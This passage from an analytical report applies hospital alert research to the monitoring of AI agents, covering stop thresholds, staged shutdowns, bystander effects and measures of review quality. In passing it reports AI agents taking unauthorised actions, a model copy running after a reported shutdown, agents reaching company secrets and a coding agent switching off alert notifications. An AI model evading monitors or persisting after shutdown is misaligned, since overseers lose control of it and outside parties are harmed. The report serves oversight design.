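Expected cost of stopping: (1 − *p*) × *C*

Expected cost of continuing: *p* × *H*

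Stopping is cheaper when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If an unattended incident is 200 times as bad as a needless stop, then *C* = 1, *H* = 200, and the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. The company should halt the job even if 99 out of 100 such alerts are false.

The crude monitor in the earlier example passes this test, since nine of its 1,009 alerts, or 0.9%, are real. If nobody answered any of its alerts, stopping every time would lose about 1,000 units a day, while letting the jobs run would lose 1,800. But there would also be a thousand needless stops a day, and staff would switch the system off long before the savings appeared. The formula treats each stop separately, so it leaves out the effect of repeated stops on staff's patience. The better monitor, which raised 109 alerts a day, would prevent the same loss with about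 100 needless stops.

The ratio of 200 is an assumption and will differ between jobs. Suppose a processor costs $3 an hour and a stop lasts from 02:30 until someone arrives at 09:00. A job on 1,000 processors loses $19,500, so an incident would have to cost $3.9 million to justify the 0.5% threshold. A job on 100,000 processors loses $1.95 million, and if the possible harm is $50 million, the threshold rises to nearly 4%. Large training runs therefore need either better evidence before an automatic stop or someone on duty who can shorten the stop.

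The formula also assumes that a stop prevents all the harm. If nine-tenths of the harm has happened by the time the software acts, a stop can prevent only 20 of the 200 units, and the threshold rises to 4.8%. When an agent is doing something like sending files out, much of the harm can happen during a 30-minute wait for a person, so it is better to pause the agent first and ask afterwards. Anthropic's new classifier ends the task before it alerts a person, and OpenAI's monitor for long-running sessions follows the same order.

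A company that counts only its own losses may underestimate *H* and so set its stopping threshold too high. In TechRadar, the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, counts roughly 30 unauthorised actions by AI agents that four developers disclosed between July and October, and estimates that about half of the incidents reached an outside party. Those outsiders had no say in whether a run continued overnight. The executive also criticises the agencies for writing mainly for developers and leaving out the organisations that developers' agents reach.

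### A hospital trial of a forced stop

Medicine has tested a forced stop on prescribing. Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, can cause dangerous bleeding when taken with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Hospital software often warns doctors about such pairs, but doctors often override the warning. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested an alert that was much harder to override.

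Researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia either to the near-total block or to usual practice. In the group with the block, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of 57.2% of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of 148 alerts in the usual-practice group.

The researchers nevertheless ended the trial early, because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. That is about one known delay for every 49 alerts, and others may have gone unnoticed. The trial mainly measured what clinicians ordered, so it can't show how many bleeds the block prevented or whether it did more good than harm.

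Even with the block, clinicians reordered the drug within ten minutes after more than four in ten alerts. Some of them probably had good reasons. People will sometimes bypass a stop if they can, but removing the bypass would have delayed more patients.

Most AI research has no direct equivalent of a patient waiting for an antibiotic. A training run that saves its state regularly can resume from the last save, so the company loses some hours and the use of expensive machines. A missed release date costs money but rarely injures anyone. This is a good reason to stop research jobs more readily than prescriptions.

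Agents that serve customers are a closer match. A hospital might use one to arrange urgent appointments, or a bank might use one to block stolen cards. Stopping either agent delays people who don't know about the alert and can't clear it. A security team's own agents may be holding off an intruder when they are stopped.

Needless stops that interrupt urgent work can change the threshold even when they are rare. Suppose 98 out of 100 needless stops cost one unit each and the other two cost 500 each. The average cost is then about 11 units, and the threshold with *H* = 200 rises from 0.5% to 5.2%. A company that averages only the ordinary stops will miss most of the cost. It would do better to identify urgent work in advance and treat it differently.

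### Clearing alerts to keep a run going

Stopping a job by default when nobody answers an alert gives a tired reviewer a reason to dismiss alerts she isn't sure about. Previously, she could ignore such an alert and the job would continue. Now the job will stop unless she clears the alert, and a colleague may be angry about the lost night. The quickest way to avoid that is to write "expected behaviour" and go back to sleep. Alerts that used to wait unread would instead be wrongly dismissed, and wrong dismissals are harder to find than unread alerts.

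How much this matters depends on how often people failed to answer before. Suppose nobody answers 20% of real alerts, and reviewers wrongly dismiss 5% of the ones they do answer. The company loses 24% of its real alerts:

0.20 + (0.80 × 0.05) = 0.24

A default stop catches the unanswered 20%, so only the wrong dismissals remain. These would have to rise from 5% to 30% before the company was worse off. But if people already answer 98% of alerts, the total loss is 6.9%, and wrong dismissals need only rise from 5% to just over 7% to cancel the benefit. A default stop is therefore most useful where night cover is poor, and a company that already answers nearly every alert could easily make things worse by adding one carelessly.

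Companies can limit hasty clearing of alerts. They can let an unsure reviewer extend the deadline once, for 30 minutes, while the job runs without outside access, so that she doesn't have to guess. For top-tier alerts, a second person can confirm the clearance, preferably someone who isn't waiting for the run's results. A clearance should also cover only the behaviour the reviewer examined, so that a new kind of alert from the same job sets a new deadline.

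The job is still running, so someone should read the overnight clearances the next morning, starting with those that took less than a minute. The agencies recommend that people verify the key facts of an incident and that models from a different family cross-check them. The same check would suit clearances, since a model related to the one under suspicion might accept the same bad explanation.

Managers also need to accept needless stops as normal. If researchers have to explain every night of lost work to an executive but nobody asks about quickly cleared alerts, reviewers will learn that wrongly clearing an alert is safer for them than stopping the system needlessly.

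### Stopping in stages

When nobody answers an alert, a company can start with a restriction that causes little disruption and impose stricter ones, up to a full shutdown, if the alert remains unanswered.

| Stop | What keeps running | Cost if the alert was false | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one action | The rest of the task | Minutes of one agent's time | An odd request to reach something outside the task |
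| Withdraw outside access | The agent, without network access or credentials | The task may fail | Repeated attempts to get round a limit |
| Pause the job and save its state | Other jobs | Idle machines until someone reviews the alert | A critical alert with no decision by its deadline |
| Pause all similar jobs | Unrelated work | A night's work for a whole team | Signs that agents are acting together |

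In the Sunday alert example, the software could withdraw the run's outside access at 02:10, when the alert arrived. Priya and Tom would still have until 02:40 to look at the evidence, but the agents could do less damage in the meantime. If neither answered, the software would pause the job. If withdrawing access costs a twentieth as much as a pause and prevents as much harm, the threshold for withdrawing it falls to about a 0.025% chance that the alert is real, or one in 4,000. A company could then withdraw access for nearly every serious alert.

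Withdrawing an agent's access takes some preparation. Participants in the NIST workshop said that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use other connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They wanted more attention paid to containing agents through their permissions and credentials. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a digital security company, advised readers of IT Brew to give each agent workload its own identity, so that staff can revoke its access separately. Many of OpenAI's agents shared one credential for the service they used as a message board, so revoking it would have cut off harmless jobs too.

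Some systems can't stop safely at an arbitrary moment. An agent that is moving customer accounts between two databases might leave some accounts in both and others in neither if it is stopped partway through. Its operators can define a safe stopping point, such as finishing the current account and then waiting. For a service that people rely on, the safe state might be handing over to a simpler program or a human operator. If there is no safe state, somebody has to be on duty for as long as the agent runs, and the company should arrange that before starting the job.

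Companies also need to test whether a stop works. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which staff tell agents to stop, then check that the agents have ceased all activity and can't reach any system. The drill should include agents working as a team. To test a default stop, staff can plant a critical alert, ask the on-call reviewer not to answer it, and see whether the job halts on time. They should then search for copies still running elsewhere, like the one OpenAI found in late July after reporting that the whole model family was shut down.

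## Whether more recipients and required acknowledgement lead to action

Many companies will copy more people in on each alert, or make recipients click to show that they have seen it, before they staff a desk or build an automatic stop. Both measures are cheaper and easy to add to existing software. Hospitals adopted both long ago, and Hardeep Singh's group at the VA hospital in Houston studied what clinicians then did about the alerts.

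### What happened to 2,359 abnormal results

Singh, Thomas and colleagues (2009), in *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, traced alerts about outpatient scans at a hospital and its five satellite clinics between November 2007 and June 2008. Of 123,638 scans, 1,196 showed something serious enough for the radiologist to send an alert. Each alert stayed in a window on the clinician's screen for two weeks or until someone opened it, which counted as acknowledging it.

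A reviewer who did not know which alerts clinicians had opened then searched the patients' records for evidence of action, such as a new test, a referral or a call to the patient. If the records showed none, the researchers usually telephoned the clinician, in case somebody had acted without writing it down. They classified an alert as lacking timely follow-up if it had led to no action after four weeks.

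*Notification of Abnormal Lab Test Results In An Electronic Medical Record* (Singh and Thomas, 2010) reports a similar study of four kinds of blood test between May and December 2008, with a 30-day limit. Of 78,158 tests, 1,163 produced alerts.

| | Scans | Laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,196 | 1,163 |
| Not opened within two weeks | 18.1% | 10.2% |
| No timely follow-up | 7.7% | 6.8% |
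| No timely follow-up, among opened alerts | 7.3% | 6.4% |
| No timely follow-up, among unopened alerts | 9.7% | 10.1% |

In two studies, one of alerts about scans and one of alerts about laboratory tests, clinicians who opened an alert were slightly more likely to act on it. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.2 for scans and 0.13 for laboratory tests), and the research group later reported no significant relationship between acknowledging an alert and timely follow-up. In the combined data, 6.8% of opened alerts and 9.8% of unopened ones lacked timely follow-up, a difference of borderline significance. Opening an alert probably goes with slightly better follow-up, though perhaps only because clinicians who are at work do both.

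Across the two studies, 171 results lacked timely follow-up, and clinicians had opened the alerts for about 138 of them, or four in five. A manager who checked only for unopened alerts would have missed all of those and investigated 336 unopened alerts, about 303 of which already had follow-up. Trainees, for example, left almost half of their scan alerts unopened, but they or a colleague had often acted anyway after reading the scan report directly or taking a call from the radiologist.

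Eleven of the 92 patients whose scans lacked timely follow-up turned out to have a new cancer. When the researchers checked the records a week after their telephone calls, clinicians had taken the right action in half of the 92 cases, so the calls often led to action when the alerts had not.

The software's design may be part of the explanation. Once a clinician opened an alert, the reminder disappeared, even if they had opened it between patients and meant to order a scan later. Hysong and colleagues found that the system had no way to track the result after that. To compensate, some clinicians kept paper notes or deliberately left a record unsigned so that the software would keep alerting them.

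The laboratory study also found that alerts pointing to a new diagnosis had about seven times the odds of lacking timely follow-up as alerts about a known condition. A patient with a known condition usually has a clinician who is already treating it. Likewise, in AI monitoring, a familiar fault usually has an engineer working on it, while an unfamiliar one may not be assigned to anyone yet.

### Alerts that went to two clinicians

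In the imaging study, about half of the alerts went to two clinicians. The second recipient should have helped, particularly because an alert counted as opened if either clinician opened it, and as followed up if either acted.

| | One recipient | Two recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 589 | 607 |
| Nobody opened it within two weeks | 12.0% | 24.0% |
| No timely follow-up | 6.6% | 8.7% |

Both recipients left an alert unopened 24% of the time. The rate would have been about 1.4% if each had been as reliable as a lone recipient and had acted independently of the other.

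The difference in follow-up is less certain, because chance could explain the gap between 6.6% and 8.7% (p = 0.17). After Singh and colleagues adjusted for the type of scan, the kind of clinician and other factors, the odds of missing follow-up were about twice as high with two recipients, but the plausible range was from 1.06 times (almost no difference) to about 3.5 times.

The researchers did not assign second alerts at random. The hospital sent one to the patient's regular doctor whenever a trainee, specialist or stand-in had ordered the scan. The study therefore compares results returned to the regular doctor who ordered the scan with results of scans that someone else ordered. In the second group, the regular doctor may not have known about the scan, and a trainee who ordered it might be in the clinic for only half a day every two weeks.

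Patients with more doctors also tend to have more complicated problems. Lyratzopoulos, Vedsted and Singh (2015), in *Understanding missed opportunities for more timely diagnosis of cancer in symptomatic patients*, point out that spreading a diagnosis over several departments and sites itself raises the risk of miscommunication. The imaging study adjusted for who had ordered the scan but not for how complicated the patient's care was, so it can't separate the effect of a second recipient from the effect of divided care.

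There is some direct evidence that recipients left alerts to each other. Seven of the clinicians the researchers telephoned volunteered that someone else was responsible for the result, and others may have thought the same without saying so. The safest conclusion is that the second alert did not provide the protection the hospital expected. It's less clear that it made things worse.

### Why people leave it to someone else

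The classic experiment is in Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom, supposedly about the problems of college life. Then one of the voices, which was a recording, begged for help during what sounded like a seizure. The researchers varied how many other people each student believed were listening and timed how long she took to leave the room and report it.

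Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported the seizure before the voice was cut off about two minutes in. That fell to 62% with one other supposed listener and 31% with four others. The students who stayed in their rooms were also concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and Darley and Latané thought they were still deciding whether to respond.

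The victim's own chances look different, because more listeners also mean more possible helpers. If *P* is the chance that any one of *n* listeners helps, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*:

One listener: 85%

Two listeners: 1 − 0.38² ≈ 86%

Five listeners: 1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 84%

The victim was almost equally likely to get help eventually from a group or a lone listener, but the group took longer. By 45 seconds, a lone listener had helped about half the time, and nobody in the groups of five had. A reviewer at home who receives a page addressed to five people is in a similar position to the listeners in those groups, since she can't see whether any of the others has opened the logs.

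The experiment had only 13 to 26 students in each of these groups, so the close match in the totals is partly luck. The 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York prompted the research, and the newspaper account of it was less accurate than people long believed. According to *bystander apathy*, a 2007 article in *American Psychologist* corrected the story but emphasised that the experiments did not depend on it.

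*The Bystander-Effect*, a meta-analysis by Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), combined studies with more than 7,700 participants and found a moderate bystander effect overall. The effect was weaker when the situation was plainly dangerous, when an attacker was present and when the bystanders were not strangers. Fischer and colleagues suggest that danger weakens the effect because people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and with less doubt.

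Colleagues on a rota know each other, which should make them more likely to act. The effect of danger depends on how clearly the alert shows it. If an alert quotes an agent planning to attack another company, there is little doubt, and several recipients may all respond. Most alerts are more ambiguous, such as a report of unusual account activity.

The closest test in a software company comes from Meta, where engineers review each other's code before the company uses it and often send a change to a whole team. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, suspected that this slowed reviews because nobody in particular was responsible. In a randomised test covering the changes of about 12,500 authors, the software added one named reviewer to changes assigned only to a team, chosen at random from the three people it rated most suitable.

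Changes spent 11.6% less time in review, and the researchers found no sign that reviewers rushed. The company then adopted the method for all changes sent only to a team. Because the assignment was random, this is better evidence for naming one person than any of the hospital evidence. But it concerns the speed of routine work, and an author waiting for a review can chase the reviewer, while nobody does that for an unread alert.

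### When two recipients beat one

Suppose a lone owner acts on 90% of her alerts. She misses 10%. If a second person receives every alert too, and each still acts 90% of the time regardless of the other, both miss an alert only 1% of the time:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

But if each relaxes because the other is there, and acts only 60% of the time, they miss more than the lone owner did:

0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16

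Two recipients do better than a lone owner who misses 10% of alerts only if each acts on more than about 68% of them. At 68%, each misses about 32%, so both miss the same alert about 10% of the time (0.32 × 0.32). With *n* recipients, each must act on more than 1 − *m*^(1/*n*) of alerts, where *m* is the share the lone owner misses.

| A lone owner acts on | Each of two must act on more than | Each of three must act on more than |
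|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 42% |
| 90% | 68% | 54% |
| 95% | 78% | 63% |
| 99% | 90% | 78% |

Extra recipients help most when the owner is unreliable. If the owner acts on 99% of alerts, two people need to relax only a little to undo the benefit. In the table, people have to relax a good deal before a group does worse than one person, so the usual warning that "everyone's job is no one's job" can be too strong. In Darley and Latané's experiment, people relaxed almost exactly to the break-even point, where a group does as well as one person.

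Naming a lead lowers the calculated miss rate. If the lead still acts on 90% of alerts because they remain hers, and a colleague who receives copies acts on only 60%, together they miss 0.10 × 0.40, or 4%. The lead's rate could fall to 75% before the pair missed more than the 10% she missed alone. This is why order matters in an escalation rule, where the backup takes over only after the owner has had a chance to act.

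Like the earlier escalation figures, these are based on the assumption that people miss alerts independently. They also leave out whether the action taken is correct, and a second person who acts but repeats the first person's mistake adds nothing.

### Whether a second person catches the first one's mistake

*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with individuals using automated aids in a flight simulation. Crews were as likely as individuals to overlook a problem that the automation had failed to flag, and as likely to follow an automated instruction that the other instruments contradicted. Training people about the tendency to trust automation made them less likely to follow contradicted instructions, but no less likely to overlook unflagged problems.

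Alert reviewers can make both kinds of error. They can overlook what the monitor missed, or accept a wrong label it gave, such as "probably a test". A second reviewer who sees the same label has the same reason to believe it.

Nurses double-check many medicines, so two people have to agree before a patient receives a dose. A 2012 review by Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, *Double Checking the Administration of Medicines*, found a single randomised trial on hospital wards, in which errors fell from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses when two nurses gave the medicines instead of one. That is a 29% reduction, or about one error prevented for every 1,200 doses. A second nurse who independently caught 90% of the first nurse's errors would have reduced errors by 90%.

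A simulation by Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018) gave a more favourable result. Every pair of emergency and intensive care nurses noticed that they had the wrong vial, compared with about half of the nurses working alone. But two-thirds of the pairs missed a miscalculated dose, and the trial had only 43 pairs. A second person seems to help most when anyone who looks can see the error, and least when finding it requires redoing the work.

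In practice, nurses' checks may also not be independent. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of them, and the two nurses checked separately in only 36 of those. In nearly all the others, one nurse told the other what she expected to find. The required double checks were not clearly associated with fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it, perhaps because they picked the doses they were unsure about.

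This matters for any rule that requires a second person to confirm a dismissal. If the first reviewer writes "red team, fine to close?" and the second clicks "agree", the company gets a signature but not an independent review. The second reviewer should read the evidence and write down her own decision before she sees the first reviewer's. That takes about twice the time, so it is practical only for a company's most serious alerts.

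### Paging safety, security and research together

OpenAI sends its most severe alerts to security and research staff together, and plans to specify when safety staff must join them. Alerting more people usually makes it more likely that someone responds in time, even if each person becomes less likely to do so. If one on-call engineer would open 95% of pages in time, three people would do better together as long as each still opens more than 63% in time. People whose phones ring in the night probably stay above that rate.

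Making several people jointly responsible for deciding how to respond to an alert is riskier than sending the alert to several people. Three people may each open the logs, understand the part they know about and assume that another is deciding.

Security staff can tell whether a connection broke a network rule, researchers can say whether the test required it, and safety staff may recognise what it means when agents that should be working separately leave each other messages. Judging the alert that on-call staff read and dismissed in June 2026 required all three kinds of knowledge, and it isn't clear that the people who assessed it had them.

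A better page would name one lead and include a different question for each of the other recipients. For example, it could name the security engineer as lead and include "Does this test need the shared service?" for the researcher and "Are these agents meant to be in contact?" for the safety reviewer. The researcher and the reviewer would then each be the only person who can answer their question, like the lone listener on the intercom. If they only received a copy marked "for information", they would have nothing to do.

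The power to stop and the power to dismiss also need different rules. OpenAI already lets anyone who receives one of its most severe pages end the experiment, which makes good use of several recipients, since any one of them can prevent harm. Dismissal works the other way. If each of three people would wrongly dismiss 5% of real alerts, and any of them can close the alert alone, the chance that at least one of them does is about 14%:

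1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14

Anyone should be able to stop the job, but only the lead should be able to close the alert, and only after the other two have answered.

Sending alerts to several people tends to do harm when they all have the same knowledge, when they can't see what the others are doing, and when there are many alerts. Three recipients triple the reading, so the invented monitor that raises 109 alerts a day would take up 27 hours of staff time instead of nine. The VA clinicians who complained of being everybody's backup were describing this extra work.

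### What should count as reviewed

An acknowledgement shows that the page arrived and lets colleagues know that someone has started on the alert, which the students on the intercom had no way to tell. But the deadline for a decision should keep running after it, and the alert should stay on the owner's screen after she opens it.

In the imaging study, Singh and colleagues recommended that alerts stay on the screen until the clinician signs a statement of what they have done. They also wanted software to track the response itself, and hospitals to publish a policy on which clinician must act. They did not test these changes, so the case for requiring a written statement rests more on common sense, and on evidence that clicking to acknowledge an alert did not ensure action, than on trials.

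The VA has since moved towards measuring follow-up. According to Baylor College of Medicine, a national VA policy from July 2023, which Singh helped revise, requires clinicians to tell patients within seven days about results that need action. The VA uses the policy in measuring its performance. A hospital can check whether clinicians told patients by using evidence outside the alert system, such as a letter to the patient.

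An alert should count as reviewed only when a named person has recorded a disposition and a reason that a colleague could check. "Expected behaviour" fails that test, because nobody can tell what the reviewer compared the behaviour with. In the earlier invented example, Tom might instead write:

"False alarm, 02:31. The agents probed this address because the test plan lists it as a target. I read the network log from 01:50 to 02:25 and found no other outside traffic."

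His colleague can check his conclusion against the plan and the log. The note also shows that he didn't examine anything before 01:50. A reviewer who has to name the rule or plan that allowed the behaviour may notice that there isn't one. In June, "it comes from the hacking test" would not have met this requirement.

Written reasons take time, so the requirement has to fit the number of alerts. At one minute each, writing reasons for 109 alerts a day would take less than two hours, but for the 1,009 from a crude monitor it would take about 17 hours. For minor alerts, reviewers can choose from a short list of reasons, as long as each reason points to a record, such as a scheduled exercise or an approved exception, and the software checks that the record exists.

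People will also learn to write reasons that only look good, much as nurses complete a double check without working separately. The company should therefore audit a random sample of closed alerts, as it would audit the alerts a filter discards, and record how often the auditor agrees with the original decision. It can then report that rate alongside the share of alerts that received a decision with a written reason by the deadline. These are better measures than the share of alerts that someone has clicked on. In the imaging study, judging follow-up by clicks would have misclassified 267 of the 1,196 alerts. Nobody had clicked on 196 of these, although they had follow-up, and the other 71 had been clicked on but not followed up.

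## Whether hospital findings hold for AI monitoring

Most of the evidence about lost alerts comes from hospitals, because AI monitoring is too new to have much of its own. When OpenAI described its monitor for coding agents in March 2026, AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* called it one of the first large-scale efforts to observe agents in live use. A company applying the hospital research has to judge how closely a reviewer reading a log resembles a doctor reading a chart.

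### What the two have in common

Hospital wards and AI alert review desks both depend on people who get tired and go home with cases unfinished. Most alerts in both settings are harmless, and several people might reasonably own each one. For an AI agent's run, these are the researcher who started it, the engineers whose systems it uses and the security team. People in both settings also have to make quick judgments outside their speciality, as when a night doctor covers another team's patients or a security engineer decides on a Saturday whether a hacking test is behaving normally.

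These similarities concern people and rotas, so findings that depend on attention, memory or knowing whose job something is will probably carry over. Outside hospitals, the students Darley and Latané studied and Meta's code reviewers also responded more slowly when responsibility was shared.

### Where they differ

A hospital alert usually starts with a doctor who wanted an answer, but an AI agent's run may have no such person because a schedule or another agent can start it. NEJM Clinician reports that in a Saudi trial of warnings about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, each warning went to the patient's own nurse and physician. An AI company has no equivalent recipient unless it appoints one before the run begins.

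Agents can also act faster than most illnesses develop. The timeline in OpenAI's technical report lists six events in the agents' activity between 19:50 and 20:54 UTC on 26 May, the last two a minute apart. In August, OpenAI allowed an hour for notification and a decision. If that hour had started with the first event, four of the six would have happened before it ended.

Reviewers may also lack agreed criteria for what is serious. The published definition of sepsis combines a suspected infection with a set rise in a score of organ damage. Even so, Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, and the University of Michigan researchers who tested its sepsis model disagreed about when a patient had sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers called Epic's reliance on billing codes imprecise. OpenAI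 was still writing its severity triggers in August 2026, so its reviewers had less guidance than clinicians have for sepsis.

A hospital can usually check later whether a flagged patient developed sepsis, although the definition is disputed, but a reviewer who closes an alert about an AI agent's odd request may never find out whether she was right. This makes it harder for an AI company to measure and reduce its mistakes.

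Reviewers at an AI company can act on weaker evidence than doctors can, because halting a research run rarely endangers a patient.

The last difference is that the monitored system may affect the monitoring, which has no real medical counterpart. Coding agents at OpenAI can in some cases try to alter the safeguards around them, according to IT Brief UK, and in October one switched off alert notifications. Unlike a patient's illness, a model that hides its purpose might try to avoid notice, so reviewers could be least likely to see the most dangerous cases. Hospital miss rates would then understate how often reviewers miss problems in AI monitoring.

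### How accurate sepsis warnings are

Sepsis warnings are the closest comparison to AI monitoring because software monitors every patient and flags a few for someone to judge. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's first sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

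The test mainly measured how often the model gave a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model got 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported. At the setting the researchers examined, it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Those figures imply that it flagged about 18% of stays.

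Tests of the same model elsewhere have produced scores from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A result from one hospital may not hold at the next, so an AI company should expect to need its own measurements.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. It beat the original at every site, scoring between 0.82 and 0.92. When it was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis.

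The score needed to catch that 60% was 14 out of 100 at one site and 37 at another. An AI company that copies another company's alert threshold, or keeps its own after changing models, could likewise get a very different catch rate.

The 60% also excludes patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour and had no blood count yet, because the model's early scores are unreliable. These patients were 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model would have caught only about 42% of the total (0.6 × 0.7). An AI monitor's published catch rate could have a similar gap if agents do harm before there is enough of a record to examine.

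### Prompt answers and better outcomes

A warning can be accurate without helping anyone. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies had measured clinical outcomes.

A 2022 study by Roy Adams and colleagues looked at outcomes with the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that mortality was 18.7% lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert nobody evaluated in that time.

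The researchers described the link between late answers to alerts and deaths only as an association, because a third factor could cause both. An overwhelmed team, for example, may answer late and also give worse care in other ways.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Two wards each receive 100 alerts, and response speed makes no difference to any patient. The quiet ward answers 80 promptly and 10% of its patients die, while the overstretched ward answers 40 promptly and 20% die.

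Deaths after a prompt answer: (8 + 8) / 120 = 13.3%

Deaths after a late answer: (2 + 12) / 80 = 17.5%

In this example, patients who got a prompt answer were 24% less likely to die, although promptness had no effect on their survival. Adams told Freethink that his team had tried to control for as many factors as possible, so the real study is better controlled than this example. The bias could also run the other way, because clinicians may respond faster to the patients who look sickest, which would hide some of the benefit.

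AI companies will have the same problem in their own records. When a job is well documented and its researcher is at her desk, alerts about it will tend to get quick answers and end harmlessly. A chart linking quick answers to harmless outcomes therefore wouldn't show that quick review prevented harm.

### Randomised trials of sepsis warnings

Assigning the warnings at random deals with much of this problem. The internal medicine review describes two trials that did this. In one, at a Thai hospital, 68.4% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with 60.1% when they did not, though the median time to antibiotics was only four minutes shorter (46 minutes rather than 50).

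The other trial covered 598 emergency patients and combined a warning in the patient's record with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks (a median of 24.1 versus 22.5). The pharmacist got a task instead of a copy for information, which may be why the second recipient helped, but the trial tested the warning and the message together, so their separate effects are unknown.

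The Saudi trial, called SCREEN and published in 2025, was much larger, with 60,055 admissions to 43 wards. Its warnings came from a simple rule based on breathing, blood pressure and mental state, not from AI. The software first recorded warnings on every ward without showing them to anyone. Staff then began to see them one group of wards at a time, with the order of the groups chosen at random.

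According to Critical Care Reviews, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the warnings, compared with 3.1% when they couldn't. After the researchers adjusted for the time period and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible warnings. The adjustment is reasonable, because 11.8% of patients in the visible-warning group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the other group. Still, the benefit appears only after adjustment, so it depends on the statistical model being right.

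How staff responded to the warnings is just as relevant to AI companies. Nurses acknowledged them for 73% of flagged patients and physicians for 72%, although the warnings went to the patient's own clinicians, who were expected to respond. The share of flagged patients who had a lactate test, one of the recommended next steps, within 12 hours rose only from 10.3% to 14.2%. Sending alerts to someone who already knows the case is useful, but here it did not ensure that they were acknowledged.

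The warnings may also have done some harm. New kidney replacement therapy was more common with visible warnings (4.5% compared with 3.6%), and so were infections with *C. difficile*, which antibiotics can bring on.

*From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency-department studies that linked alert systems to a 19% lower risk of death. If many of those studies were observational, pooling them would repeat the TREWS problem on a larger scale. Kshatri argues that hospitals should judge an alert by whether it changes care safely, which is also a sensible test for an AI monitor. On that test, the trials give fair evidence that warnings speed up treatment and weaker evidence that they save lives.

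### What each remedy borrows from the hospital

The correction at the Houston hospital worked because each patient already had a primary care clinician, and the hospital only had to stop the software from bypassing them. An AI company has to assign someone to that role, for example by refusing to start any job without a named owner who can stop the job. With such a rule, the finding should also apply to AI monitoring.

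I-PASS, a scripted handoff for doctors, helps with cases that outlast a shift and knowledge that only the outgoing doctor has. If reviewers settle most alerts in 20 minutes, they'll have few to hand over and little to gain from a script. The agent's log will also still be there in the morning, whereas a patient's symptoms at 3 a.m. may go unrecorded, so the script only needs to cover the reviewer's reasoning.

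Hospital evidence that fewer alarms are safe is a poor guide for AI monitoring. Nurses visit their patients anyway and may notice trouble that a stricter alarm setting has silenced, but nobody routinely checks on an agent, so a discarded alert may have been the only sign of trouble. Having fewer useless alerts probably still helps reviewers much as it helps nurses.

The same caution applies to muting repeat alerts. Wong and colleagues modelled a system that suppresses further warnings about a patient for eight hours after the first. Its correct warnings came a median of 1.9 to 10.3 hours before sepsis, depending on the site. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents reached the company's secrets less than three hours after the alert, so an eight-hour mute would have covered the whole event.

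Kaiser Permanente's central desk of remote nurses had up to 12 hours' notice that a patient might deteriorate, a similar record for every patient, and a colleague at the hospital who could go to the bedside. At an AI company, a central service that can halt any job is a good substitute for that colleague. The company is unlikely to get similar notice, since its monitors mostly flag things that agents have already done. Its reviewers would also need each team to write down what its agents are supposed to do.

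The Philadelphia trial of a forced stop is the poorest match for AI monitoring. It blocked doctors who were at the keyboard, while a default stop acts when nobody is there, and the harm it did came from delayed treatment. It is therefore weak evidence against stopping research runs. But many clinicians got around the block, and that finding probably carries over, because it requires only that people are in a hurry and have a workaround.

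### Measuring reviewers with planted alerts

An AI company could settle some of these questions by testing its own reviewers, as airports do with baggage screeners. Software adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener spots them. This lets the airport check screeners against known answers even though real weapons are rare.

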